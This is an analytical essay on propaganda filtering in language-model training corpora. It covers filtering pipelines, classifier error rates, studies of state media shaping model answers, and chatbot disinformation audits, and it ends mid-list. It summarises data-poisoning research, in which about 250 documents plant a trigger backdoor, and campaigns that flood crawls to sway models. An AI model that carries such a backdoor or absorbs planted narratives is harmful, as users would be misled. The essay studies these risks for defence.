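# Who decides what counts as propaganda in an AI training corpus

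## How text is filtered out of a training corpus

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, fragment by fragment, across an enormous collection of existing writing called its training corpus. Developers call the first and largest stage of this learning pretraining. Most of the corpus comes from the open web, but most web text never enters it. Developers use rules and programs called filters to remove duplicates, spam, pornography, broken pages and writing they consider poor. Some also remove political text that they, or somebody whose judgment they rely on, call propaganda.

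Suppose a news site publishes an article defending a government's conduct in a war, and a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects it. Months later, a classifier (a program that scores documents for some property) gives the article 0.83 out of 1 for propaganda. The developer's limit is 0.80, so the developer removes the article along with a few million others, and the model never trains on it. The article may have been propaganda, but nobody at the company read it, and its score depends on a definition that somebody wrote and on examples that somebody labelled. In a real case, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) removed Russian-language text that they regarded as propaganda from the corpus of a model for 34 European languages, as they describe in *TildeOpen LLM*.

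### From web crawl to final mix

Training corpora usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full counts for an English corpus that the Chinese company Meituan made from twelve years of Common Crawl data.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 184.9 billion |
| After removing exact duplicates | 41.4 billion |
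| After a blocklist of web addresses | 39.1 billion |
| After rules about the form of the text | 34.2 billion |
| After a classifier | 23.2 billion |

About one document in eight remains at this point, with a search for near-duplicates and a final selection still to come. Political judgments can enter at every stage, and at most stages they can enter unintentionally.

Filtering starts with which pages the archive holds and what language they are in. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used corpus built from one month of Common Crawl. In a sample of its pages, 51% were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, though server location is only a rough guide to who wrote a page. Programs that detect language then skew the corpus further.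 Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten common filters over 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and detectors also mistook foreign names for foreign text. An English-language newspaper in Seoul presumably loses pages this way, regardless of its politics.

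Deduplication reduces the weight of any text that many sites reprint, whether that text is news agency copy or a government's script. The step looks harmless and is standard practice. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists it for C4 and three of C4's best-known successors.

The next filter is the blocklist, a list of web domains whose pages are all removed. Such lists are still common in corpus building, according to *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-first model. Meituan's list covered spam and adult sites, but the same technique can block a news outlet. The political decision is most visible here, because someone has to enter the outlet by name. That single entry removes everything the outlet has published, including non-political pages such as football results.

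The next rules concern form, and cover minimum length, share of symbols and share of letters. They have no political content, but they reflect a view of which text deserves protection. Li and colleagues found that the conventional rules would have left only 12.7 billion documents, largely because formulas and short technical notes failed them. The researchers therefore loosened the rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from this stage, but not political pages.

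Classifiers make the last large cut, some by scoring text for quality and others by detecting dangerous content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a "sensitive content classifier" that detects "policy-prohibited data". Which political text this removes, if any, depends on the policy. A company subject to a strict censorship law could describe this step in the same words as a company subject to none.

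Finally, the developer mixes what remains, taking more from some sources and less from others, and usually checks the mix by training small models on it and testing them. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the developers chose tests that prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code. A mix with less political reporting might score almost the same on such tests, so nobody would have a reason to notice the change.

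### How a document classifier is built

Running a large language model over tens of billions of documents would cost too much, so developers use a large model, or people, to train a small one.

Someone first writes an instruction for labelling documents, for example to rate how far a text is meant to manipulate its readers on behalf of a government. Someone then draws a sample of documents, and labellers apply the instruction to it. At Meituan, the sample was 500,000 documents and the labeller was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developers next train a small model to reproduce those labels (Meituan's had 300 million parameters) and use it to score the whole corpus. Finally, they choose a threshold, the score at which a document counts as flagged. Li and colleagues set thresholds for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any document that fell short on any of them. This removed about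 a third of what was left at that stage.

A propaganda filter depends on the definition in its instruction, which is where people expect political judgments to enter, but the other steps matter too. If the sample contains war reporting from one side only, the small model is trained without examples from the other side for comparison. If the labeller is another company's language model, the filter picks up that model's leanings, even though nobody chose them. The threshold determines how much doubtful text is removed, to the disadvantage of one side or the other.

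A small model learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may have little to do with the instruction. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports quality classifiers that had partly learned to measure document length. In one case the bias persisted after the researchers removed long documents from the good examples, and disappeared only when they shortened the bad examples to match. Similarly, if most of a propaganda classifier's positive examples come from one country's state outlets, it might learn the names of that country's towns and ministers, and flag an independent reporter's articles about the same places.

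Two classifiers with the same purpose may also disagree. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared two programs that corpus builders had used to find harmful language. One program flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the other flagged. Both searched for insults and profanity, which should be much easier to recognise than propaganda.

### Measuring the errors

A small example is enough to define four measures of how a classifier errs. In this example, a corpus holds 1,000 news articles, of which 20 are propaganda by some agreed definition. The classifier flags 30 articles, of which 15 are propaganda and 15 are ordinary journalism.

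- Prevalence is the share of all articles that are propaganda: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged articles that deserved the flag: 15 of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of the propaganda that the classifier caught: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of ordinary articles that it flagged anyway: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.

A developer could truthfully report a false positive rate of 1.5% even if half of the articles its classifier removed were removed by mistake, because ordinary articles far outnumber propaganda. The rarer propaganda is, the larger the share of mistaken removals. In a corpus where only 2 articles in 1,000 are propaganda, the same classifier would flag about 15 ordinary articles per 1,000 while catching one or two real cases. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that are propaganda, would fall to roughly 9%.

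Even a small error rate also affects many documents at the scale of the web. Li and colleagues found that their rules had 90% precision on a sample. The rules removed 4.9 billion documents, so if the sample was typical, they removed nearly half a billion by mistake.

### The unintended politics of quality filters

A propaganda filter removes a specified kind of text and keeps the rest. Many quality filters instead keep a specified kind and remove everything else. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) draws this distinction. Filters of the second type discard text that nobody has described or objected to, and they can discard most of a collection. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages in OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, are the top 10% of an already cleaned collection.

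The best-studied case is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The developers took books, Wikipedia and pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up, and trained a simple classifier to tell these from random web pages. The filter had no written instruction and counted text as good if it resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

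Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Papers from urban, educated and wealthier areas also scored higher, though each effect was modest on its own. When the researchers added the 2016 vote to their model, a county ten points more Republican had scores about one point lower, and the effects of wealth and rural location were no longer significant. They warn against concluding that the filter is partisan, because Republican voting and rural life are so closely linked that their effects cannot be separated statistically. They think wealth and geography are the likelier cause, which seems right. Even so, a filter can remove more text from Republican areas without detecting party loyalty.

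The same study also compared the filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. One article, which accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93 out of 1. The filter was responding to the style and subject of professional news, and unreliable outlets can supply both. Developers therefore probably can't rely on a quality filter to remove propaganda, since well-edited propaganda should pass easily. The filter may also remove honest but clumsily written local blogs.

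Lucy and colleagues also found that filters favoured news, on a much larger scale. They simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages. Three classifiers whose examples of good text included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept between 27% and 32% of pages from news and media sites. However, the filters generally removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, which the researchers had not expected.

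C4's creators used a crude filter that deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of the deleted pages and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics, and some of the pages discussed legislation on same-sex marriage. They estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

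Newer filters still have this problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The share of documents in African American Language ranged from 0.18% in a lightly filtered corpus to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. These percentages are unreliable, because native speakers who checked a sample recognised the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the detection software had flagged. The direction of the bias agrees with the earlier work.

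Quality filtering is optional. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists well-known corpora whose makers did not use it, and treats its benefit as an open question. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared open corpora with different cleaning methods and found that the method had only a limited effect on their overall political content. General cleaning seems to change whose writing is included more than it changes the balance between left and right, though a filter aimed at political text could behave quite differently.

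### How corpus removal differs from platform removal

An article removed from a training corpus is still on the web for anyone to read, so removing it is much milder than a social platform deleting a post. Some authors would welcome the removal, since, as Lucy and colleagues point out, not everyone wants their writing used for training.

Mistakes are harder to notice when text is filtered out of a training corpus than when a post is removed from a platform. A person whose post is removed can see that it is gone and complain, and followers who open the link find nothing there. A writer whose article is filtered out of a corpus gets no message and sees no change. A reader who asks a chatbot about a war gets a fluent answer, with no sign that any reporting is missing. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filters for image collections, cites earlier research that describes data cleaning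 as a hard-to-detect form of erasure.

Outsiders can seldom check how a training corpus was filtered. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that most leading laboratories filter their data in some basic way for safety. But Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers increasingly withheld the details. The reports on GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any method for filtering harmful text.

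A finished model is also hard to correct. OpenAI discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had let test questions through one of its filters. Retraining would have cost too much, as Dodge and colleagues recount, so the company kept the model and estimated the bug's effect instead. Gaps left by filtering can also persist. Rathi and Radford deliberately removed medical documents from a corpus, and their largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. They had removed a whole subject, so losing some articles on one war would leave a much smaller gap. But to fill it, a developer would have to learn which articles were missing and then pay for more training, whereas a platform can restore a wrongly deleted post in minutes.

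## Checking whether propaganda in a corpus changes the model

A developer should find out what propaganda does to a model before building a filter to remove it, because mistaken removals are hard to notice and expensive to repair. A corpus can contain a lot of propaganda that barely affects the model's answers. A chatbot can also repeat propaganda that wasn't in its corpus, because most chatbots now search the web while answering.

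The most thorough evidence concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies. Five are on Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or selects, no matter who publishes it.

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The researchers started with two collections of text they could trace to the Chinese state. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had linked to central government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, the Communist Party leader. They then looked for overlapping text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their shared five-word sequences and chose a cut-off after research assistants read sample pairs. Among pairs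 just above the cut-off, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and another in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate, but the rate for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions ranged from 3% to 24%, and was highest for meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Removing every match would barely shrink the corpus, but it would remove almost a quarter of the pages that mention those meetings.

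Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it counts the state's text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched the same way for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist covering all of those domains would leave nearly nine in ten of the matches in the corpus.

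A document that matches is not necessarily propaganda. Most matched pages shared only some passages with the state's articles, often because a web page mixes several items. A foreign news report that quotes a Chinese communiqué at length could also match. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or influences, so the corpus probably contains more of this material than the matches show. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so CulturaX can only suggest what those corpora contain.

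The researchers also tested what five commercial models had memorised. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the state collections, and about as many typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the rest of CulturaX. By the researchers' measure, the state phrases were harder to guess, so predictable wording does not explain the result.

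The companies very probably trained on this text, but the test cannot show how much of it they used, because the researchers deliberately chose the phrases most likely to be memorized. A model that can complete a slogan also won't necessarily present it as true, and might still describe it as a slogan when a user asks about it.

### Training a model on more state text

The ideal experiment would train several large models from scratch on different corpora, which costs far too much for a university team. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They made three versions:

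- One trained on news articles that the government had scripted.
- One trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled outlets, which resembled the scripted ones in topic, year and length.
- One trained on random CulturaX pages that did not match the state collections.

All three versions then had the same English-language training in how to answer questions. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

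After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be 50%. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some changes were large. The original model answered that China was an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy, while the version trained on random pages still called the country autocratic.

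All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable overall, but scripted news had the strongest effect, which rules out the idea that any Chinese text would have done the same. The experiment didn't include a version trained on independent Chinese reporting about the same events, so it can't show how much of the slant would disappear if a developer replaced the state's articles with independent ones.

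The conditions also favoured a strong result. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could account for much of what it learned in the language, and those articles came last in training, when new text tends to have the most influence. A commercial model is trained on the same articles among millions of other Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as demonstrating a plausible mechanism, which seems fair. Quoting the 80% as an estimate of propaganda's effect on ChatGPT is a misuse of the figure.

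The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the training text, but the researchers saw some effect in English too.

### Comparing answers across languages

If state media influence commercial models, questions in Chinese should get more favourable answers about China than the same questions in English, because a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the country, institution or leader in question. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version 75% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

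The researchers repeated the comparison on four models, with a language model as the judge. The share of Chinese answers judged more favourable ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model had the larger gap in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic pair. The gap also appeared when the researchers used 822 messages that real ChatGPT users had written about Xi or the Party, though they estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their source concerned Chinese politics.

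A gap between a model's answers in different languages is easier to measure than to explain. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly without any instruction from the state. Developers also shape a model's answers after pretraining, perhaps more carefully in English. The control questions make it unlikely that the model is just more positive in Chinese generally, but they do not distinguish the effect of state media from that of other Chinese writing about China.

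The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, so that the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked about each country in its national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so it isn't a general effect of those languages.

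This is still a correlation across 37 countries that differ in many other ways. Governments that script the news usually suppress rival accounts as well, and Waight and colleagues treat both as forms of media control. If a model favors a government because its corpus contains too much state text, removing that text should help. If the cause is that critical reporting in the language hardly exists, removing state text leaves the model with even less text to train on and may not change the slant at all.

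The researchers acknowledge that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. Their argument is strong support for the claim that state text influences models. It is weaker evidence of how large the influence is, which no study measured in a commercial model. Most of the models in the main tests are now old, although the team repeated the memorisation test and the two audits, on China and on the 37 countries, with the newest models available at publication.

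### The Pravda network and the 250-document result

Chinese newspapers print scripted articles for Chinese readers, and any effect on language models is probably unintended. But the operators of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have used AI tools to publish millions of articles, may intend to influence models. Several research groups suspect that the operators write mainly for crawlers and search engines. One of these groups, the American Sunlight Project, calls this tactic of flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it "LLM grooming".

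*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a DFRLab study from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found 37 of the Pravda network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

DFRLab thinks the pages will almost certainly skew future models, but it could not test this. Its memory test needed a very large model that only continues text and has not been trained as a chatbot. The one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

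The researchers tried older material instead. They gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or its articles may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise them, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

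A third operation, a group of Chinese public relations firms known as Glassbridge, mostly failed because its sites load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. The archive therefore holds empty pages, so a site's presence in Common Crawl is a poor guide to whether its articles reached a model. A model reciting one RT article is also weak evidence that any model's opinions have shifted.

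DFRLab also repeats a popular claim that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise a large model's answers. The claim goes back to a study of backdoors, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in a prompt, and then does something the attacker chose, such as producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text), and found that an attacker needs about the same number of documents regardless of model and corpus size.

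This is an important security result, but it provides almost no evidence about political opinion. A trigger phrase can be a string that occurs nowhere else, so no other document trains the model to react differently to it. A model's opinion about the war in Ukraine, however, depends on everything in the corpus about the war. The backdoor experiments therefore don't show that 250 articles could make a model support the Kremlin, or that a filter must catch nearly every article to be useful.

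### State media in English web crawls

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) give a better sense of scale with a much broader count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora made from Common Crawl. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media too, and used an outside database to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from editorially independent ones.

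State media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% at a peak in early 2017, and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets' part of that share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent public and state media | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

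Controlled outlets gained a little, while independent ones almost vanished. Li, Haider and colleagues trace two sudden shifts to separate causes. The number of controlled pages more than doubled in 2016. Independent pages fell several-fold in 2024 because their publishers had begun to block web crawlers, which most controlled outlets had not done.

The figures have some weaknesses. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and by 2025 the database had moved some American outlets into the controlled group. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The researchers also calculated state media's share of all web pages, and its share of news pages alone must be higher. State media's share is far larger in several small languages than in English.

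For English, though, these numbers make the case for a filter look weak. It would affect less than 0.2% of pages and could not bring back the broadcasters that left. A developer worried about balance might achieve more by paying to use those broadcasters' archives.

### Why tests of chatbots disagree

Tests of finished chatbots seem to offer a more direct answer, but their results range from reassuring to alarming. In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to question six popular chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they did fairly well. Three months later, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit company, reported much worse results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. An earlier test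 of four chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found hardly any problem.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | About three-quarters of answers refuted the story |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims on pro-Kremlin sites with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, from well-known falsehoods to very obscure ones | 5% of answers supported the claim |

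Part of the gap comes from scoring. The Global Disinformation Index counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%. Excluding those answers, about 28% of all Claude's answers and 57% of Mistral's repeated a claim without challenging it. Claude's figure is close to the average failure rate of about a quarter in NPR's test, which did not include Mistral. The two measures still differ, since NPR would have counted some hedged answers as failures.

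Refusals complicate the scoring further, because a chatbot that declines to discuss Taiwan is unhelpful but has not repeated a falsehood. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

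The choice of questions probably matters even more. All the stories in NPR's test had spread on websites and social media, and NewsGuard had fact-checked each of them. The Global Disinformation Index instead looked for data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the organisation, it had not, so mainstream outlets had no reason to write about it and only Russian state sources did. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

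The 2025 test supports this explanation. Of its 416 answers, 34 cited Pravda sites, nearly all in response to very specific questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it on purpose.

Small countries may be especially vulnerable. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes fake videos of foreign rock stars criticising the Armenian prime minister. Months after fact-checkers had debunked the videos, four chatbots affirmed in 11 of 24 answers that world-famous artists had criticised him.

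The low and high failure rates can therefore both be right, because the tests used different questions. Neither test drew its questions from what people ordinarily ask. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the test queries were rare in normal use, which is a reasonable objection to reading any of these rates as a user's actual risk.

### Separating live search from training

A bigger limitation of these tests for anyone deciding what to filter from a corpus is that the chatbots almost certainly found most of this material by searching the web. The false stories NPR tested first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the chatbots answered in mid-July with web access. The Volnoye claim also dates from July 2026. Developers finish collecting a corpus months before they release a model, so removing the material found by searching from a training corpus would not have changed the chatbots'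 answers.

Failure rates can also shift a lot when only the product changes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a yearly NewsGuard audit in which the failure rate doubled after developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the rate rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero.

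Li, Haider and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieved text in an experiment on territorial disputes by changing only the documents that four already trained models could consult. With Wikipedia articles, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia's account more often in seven of eight settings. With state media, agreement fell in eight of sixteen settings and rose in two. Answers in different languages differed most when the models consulted a country's English-language outlets, which address foreigners.

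Developers can filter search results more easily than a corpus, because they can change a list of blocked sites at any time without retraining. But blocking sites may not be enough. When the Global Disinformation Index had Claude exclude 191 sites from its searches, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

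A test meant to inform corpus filtering should therefore turn search off. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the Institute of the Estonian Language did this, asking 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda in English, Estonian and Russian. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models came top and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also did the scoring, after disinformation experts had checked it, so the ranking deserves some caution. A high score might come from a cleaner corpus, later training in how to answer, or a more capable model.

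Comparing a model's answers across languages with web search off tests the corpus more directly. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* does this for political questions. In September 2026, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus answered correctly in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. A difference between languages suggests that the training text or later tuning differs, but does not by itself show which language has the propaganda problem.

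The test that most closely matches a developer's decision would be to train two models on the same corpus, one with the suspect text and one without it, and question both in every relevant language with search turned off. None of these studies did this. Waight and colleagues added state text to a model but did not remove any. Their model fits on a single graphics processor, though, so a company that can afford to train a commercial model can afford a small version of this comparison.

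A third model would also be worth training, on the full corpus plus articles that refute the propaganda. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers. If the third model did as well as the filtered one, the developer could keep the suspect documents without having to decide which are propaganda.

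## Choosing a definition that can be applied

A developer who decides to filter out propaganda has to tell the labellers, whether people or a language model, what to look for. Scholars have defined propaganda in dozens of ways since the 1920s, but most of these definitions were written for readers with time to study a whole campaign, while a labeller has a few minutes to judge one web page.

The definitions draw on five criteria: who is speaking, what the speaker intends, which techniques the text uses, whether it is false, and whether somebody is secretly coordinating it. Many definitions combine two or three of these.

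### What each criterion asks of a labeller

The easiest definition to apply is based on who published the text. If propaganda is whatever a state-controlled outlet publishes, a labeller needs only the web address and a list of outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues took their list from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets into seven levels by funding, ownership and editorial control. They counted the three most controlled levels as state-controlled. But few scholars limit propaganda to governments. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, quoted in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?*, defined it in terms of methods employed by "an organized group". Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, used the word in his 1928 book *Propaganda* for any sustained effort to shape how the public relates to a company, an idea or a group, which would include a soap manufacturer's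 press releases.

Other definitions depend on intent. O'Donnell and Jowett (2018), in *How to Analyze Propaganda*, define propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in the way the propagandist wants. A labeller would have to know who commissioned a text and what they hoped to gain. O'Donnell and Jowett admit that finding the purpose takes "considerable investigation", and their method has ten steps. Ellul did not think intent was always necessary. *Propaganda by Jacques Ellul* quotes his account of "sociological propaganda", an ideology that spreads through ordinary social life without a deliberate campaign.

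The American political scientist Harold Lasswell described propaganda in 1927 as the management of collective attitudes by manipulating significant symbols. This shifts attention to technique, which a labeller can look for with only the text and a list of techniques. But advertisers, preachers and charities use the same ones.

A labeller who tested for falsity would have to fact-check every claim, and most scholars reject this test anyway. Propaganda "may use truth, half-truths or lies", according to a 2009 definition quoted in the Media Education Lab's *What is Propaganda?* The philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) that a propagandist's claim can be both true and sincere. His central case is a message that appeals to an ideal, such as freedom, while undermining it. To recognise such a message, a labeller would have to take a position on what freedom requires,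 which political camps disagree about.

A labeller cannot detect covert coordination from a single document. *Network Propaganda* (Benkler, Faris and Roberts, 2018) studies how whole networks of American outlets repeat and amplify stories. A labeller would need to see the other copies of a text, their dates and their publishers. Even that may not be enough, because partisan outlets may copy one another without anybody directing them. Scholars also disagree about whether secrecy matters. According to *Politics and Propaganda*, the real power of propaganda lies in its ability to conceal itself. One definition in the Illinois collection instead requires a "conscious and open" attempt at influence.

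### Six documents under five criteria

Suppose a labeller receives these six documents:

- An accurate BBC report on a border clash, which quotes a minister calling the other side "butchers".
- A report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that gives correct figures for the damage from a flood.
- An editorial from Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the American government, that argues calmly for sanctions and presents this as the government's view.
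- An opposition party's leaflet that calls ministers crooks and tells voters that everyone is switching sides.
- An RT story, in the dry style of a news agency, that falsely reports that a European city has run out of heating fuel.
- A health ministry's poster that uses a frightening but accurate picture to urge parents to vaccinate their children.

| Document | State control | Intent to persuade | Listed technique | False | Covertly coordinated |
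|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC report | No | Unknown | Yes, in a quotation | No | Unknown |
| Xinhua flood report | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| Voice of America editorial | No on 2024 labels, yes on 2025 labels | Yes | No | Mostly opinion | No |
| Party leaflet | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly opinion | No |
| False RT story | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Health poster | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

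No two columns match, so the choice of criterion determines which documents are removed from the corpus. Combining the criteria doesn't help much. The health poster meets three criteria and the false RT story only two, so a developer who ranked documents by how many they meet would remove the poster first.

Three of the documents are clearly meant to persuade, because their writers openly ask for something. The labeller can't tell whether the reporters at the BBC, Xinhua and RT wanted to inform readers or sway them, or whether RT's falsehood was an honest mistake. A filter for visible intent would therefore remove honest advocacy and keep propaganda that looks like news.

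Researchers occasionally see the intent. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites of a pro-Russian operation, whose operators had apparently used a language model to rewrite existing news. One published article accidentally included the model's checklist of ten instructions, among them to condemn the French president, speak well of Vladimir Putin and leave out any mention of other media. Relative to their length, the operation's articles also contained about a third as many quoted sentences as mainstream French articles. But plenty of honest opinion pieces quote nobody, so without the checklist a labeller would have had to guess the intent. Icard and colleagues point out that detection methods based on the text have no access to what the operator asked for.

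Asking the author may not settle the matter either. The director John Ford made *The Battle of Midway* to strengthen Americans' resolve during the Second World War. When his editor asked whether it would be a propaganda film, Ford told him never to use that word again, as O'Donnell and Jowett (2018) recount in *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*

Judging real web pages by their source also gives different results from judging them by their content. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judged whether each supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative. A blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites caught only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative they were judged against. It missed, for example, a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing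 that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe.

### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

Technique looks like the fairest of the five criteria, because a labeller can apply it without knowing who wrote the text. Americans tried it on a large scale before the Second World War. In 1937 Edward Filene, a department store owner and supporter of President Roosevelt's New Deal, agreed to fund an Institute for Propaganda Analysis under Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University. That November the Institute published *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), which listed seven devices:

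- Name calling attaches an ugly label to a person or idea.
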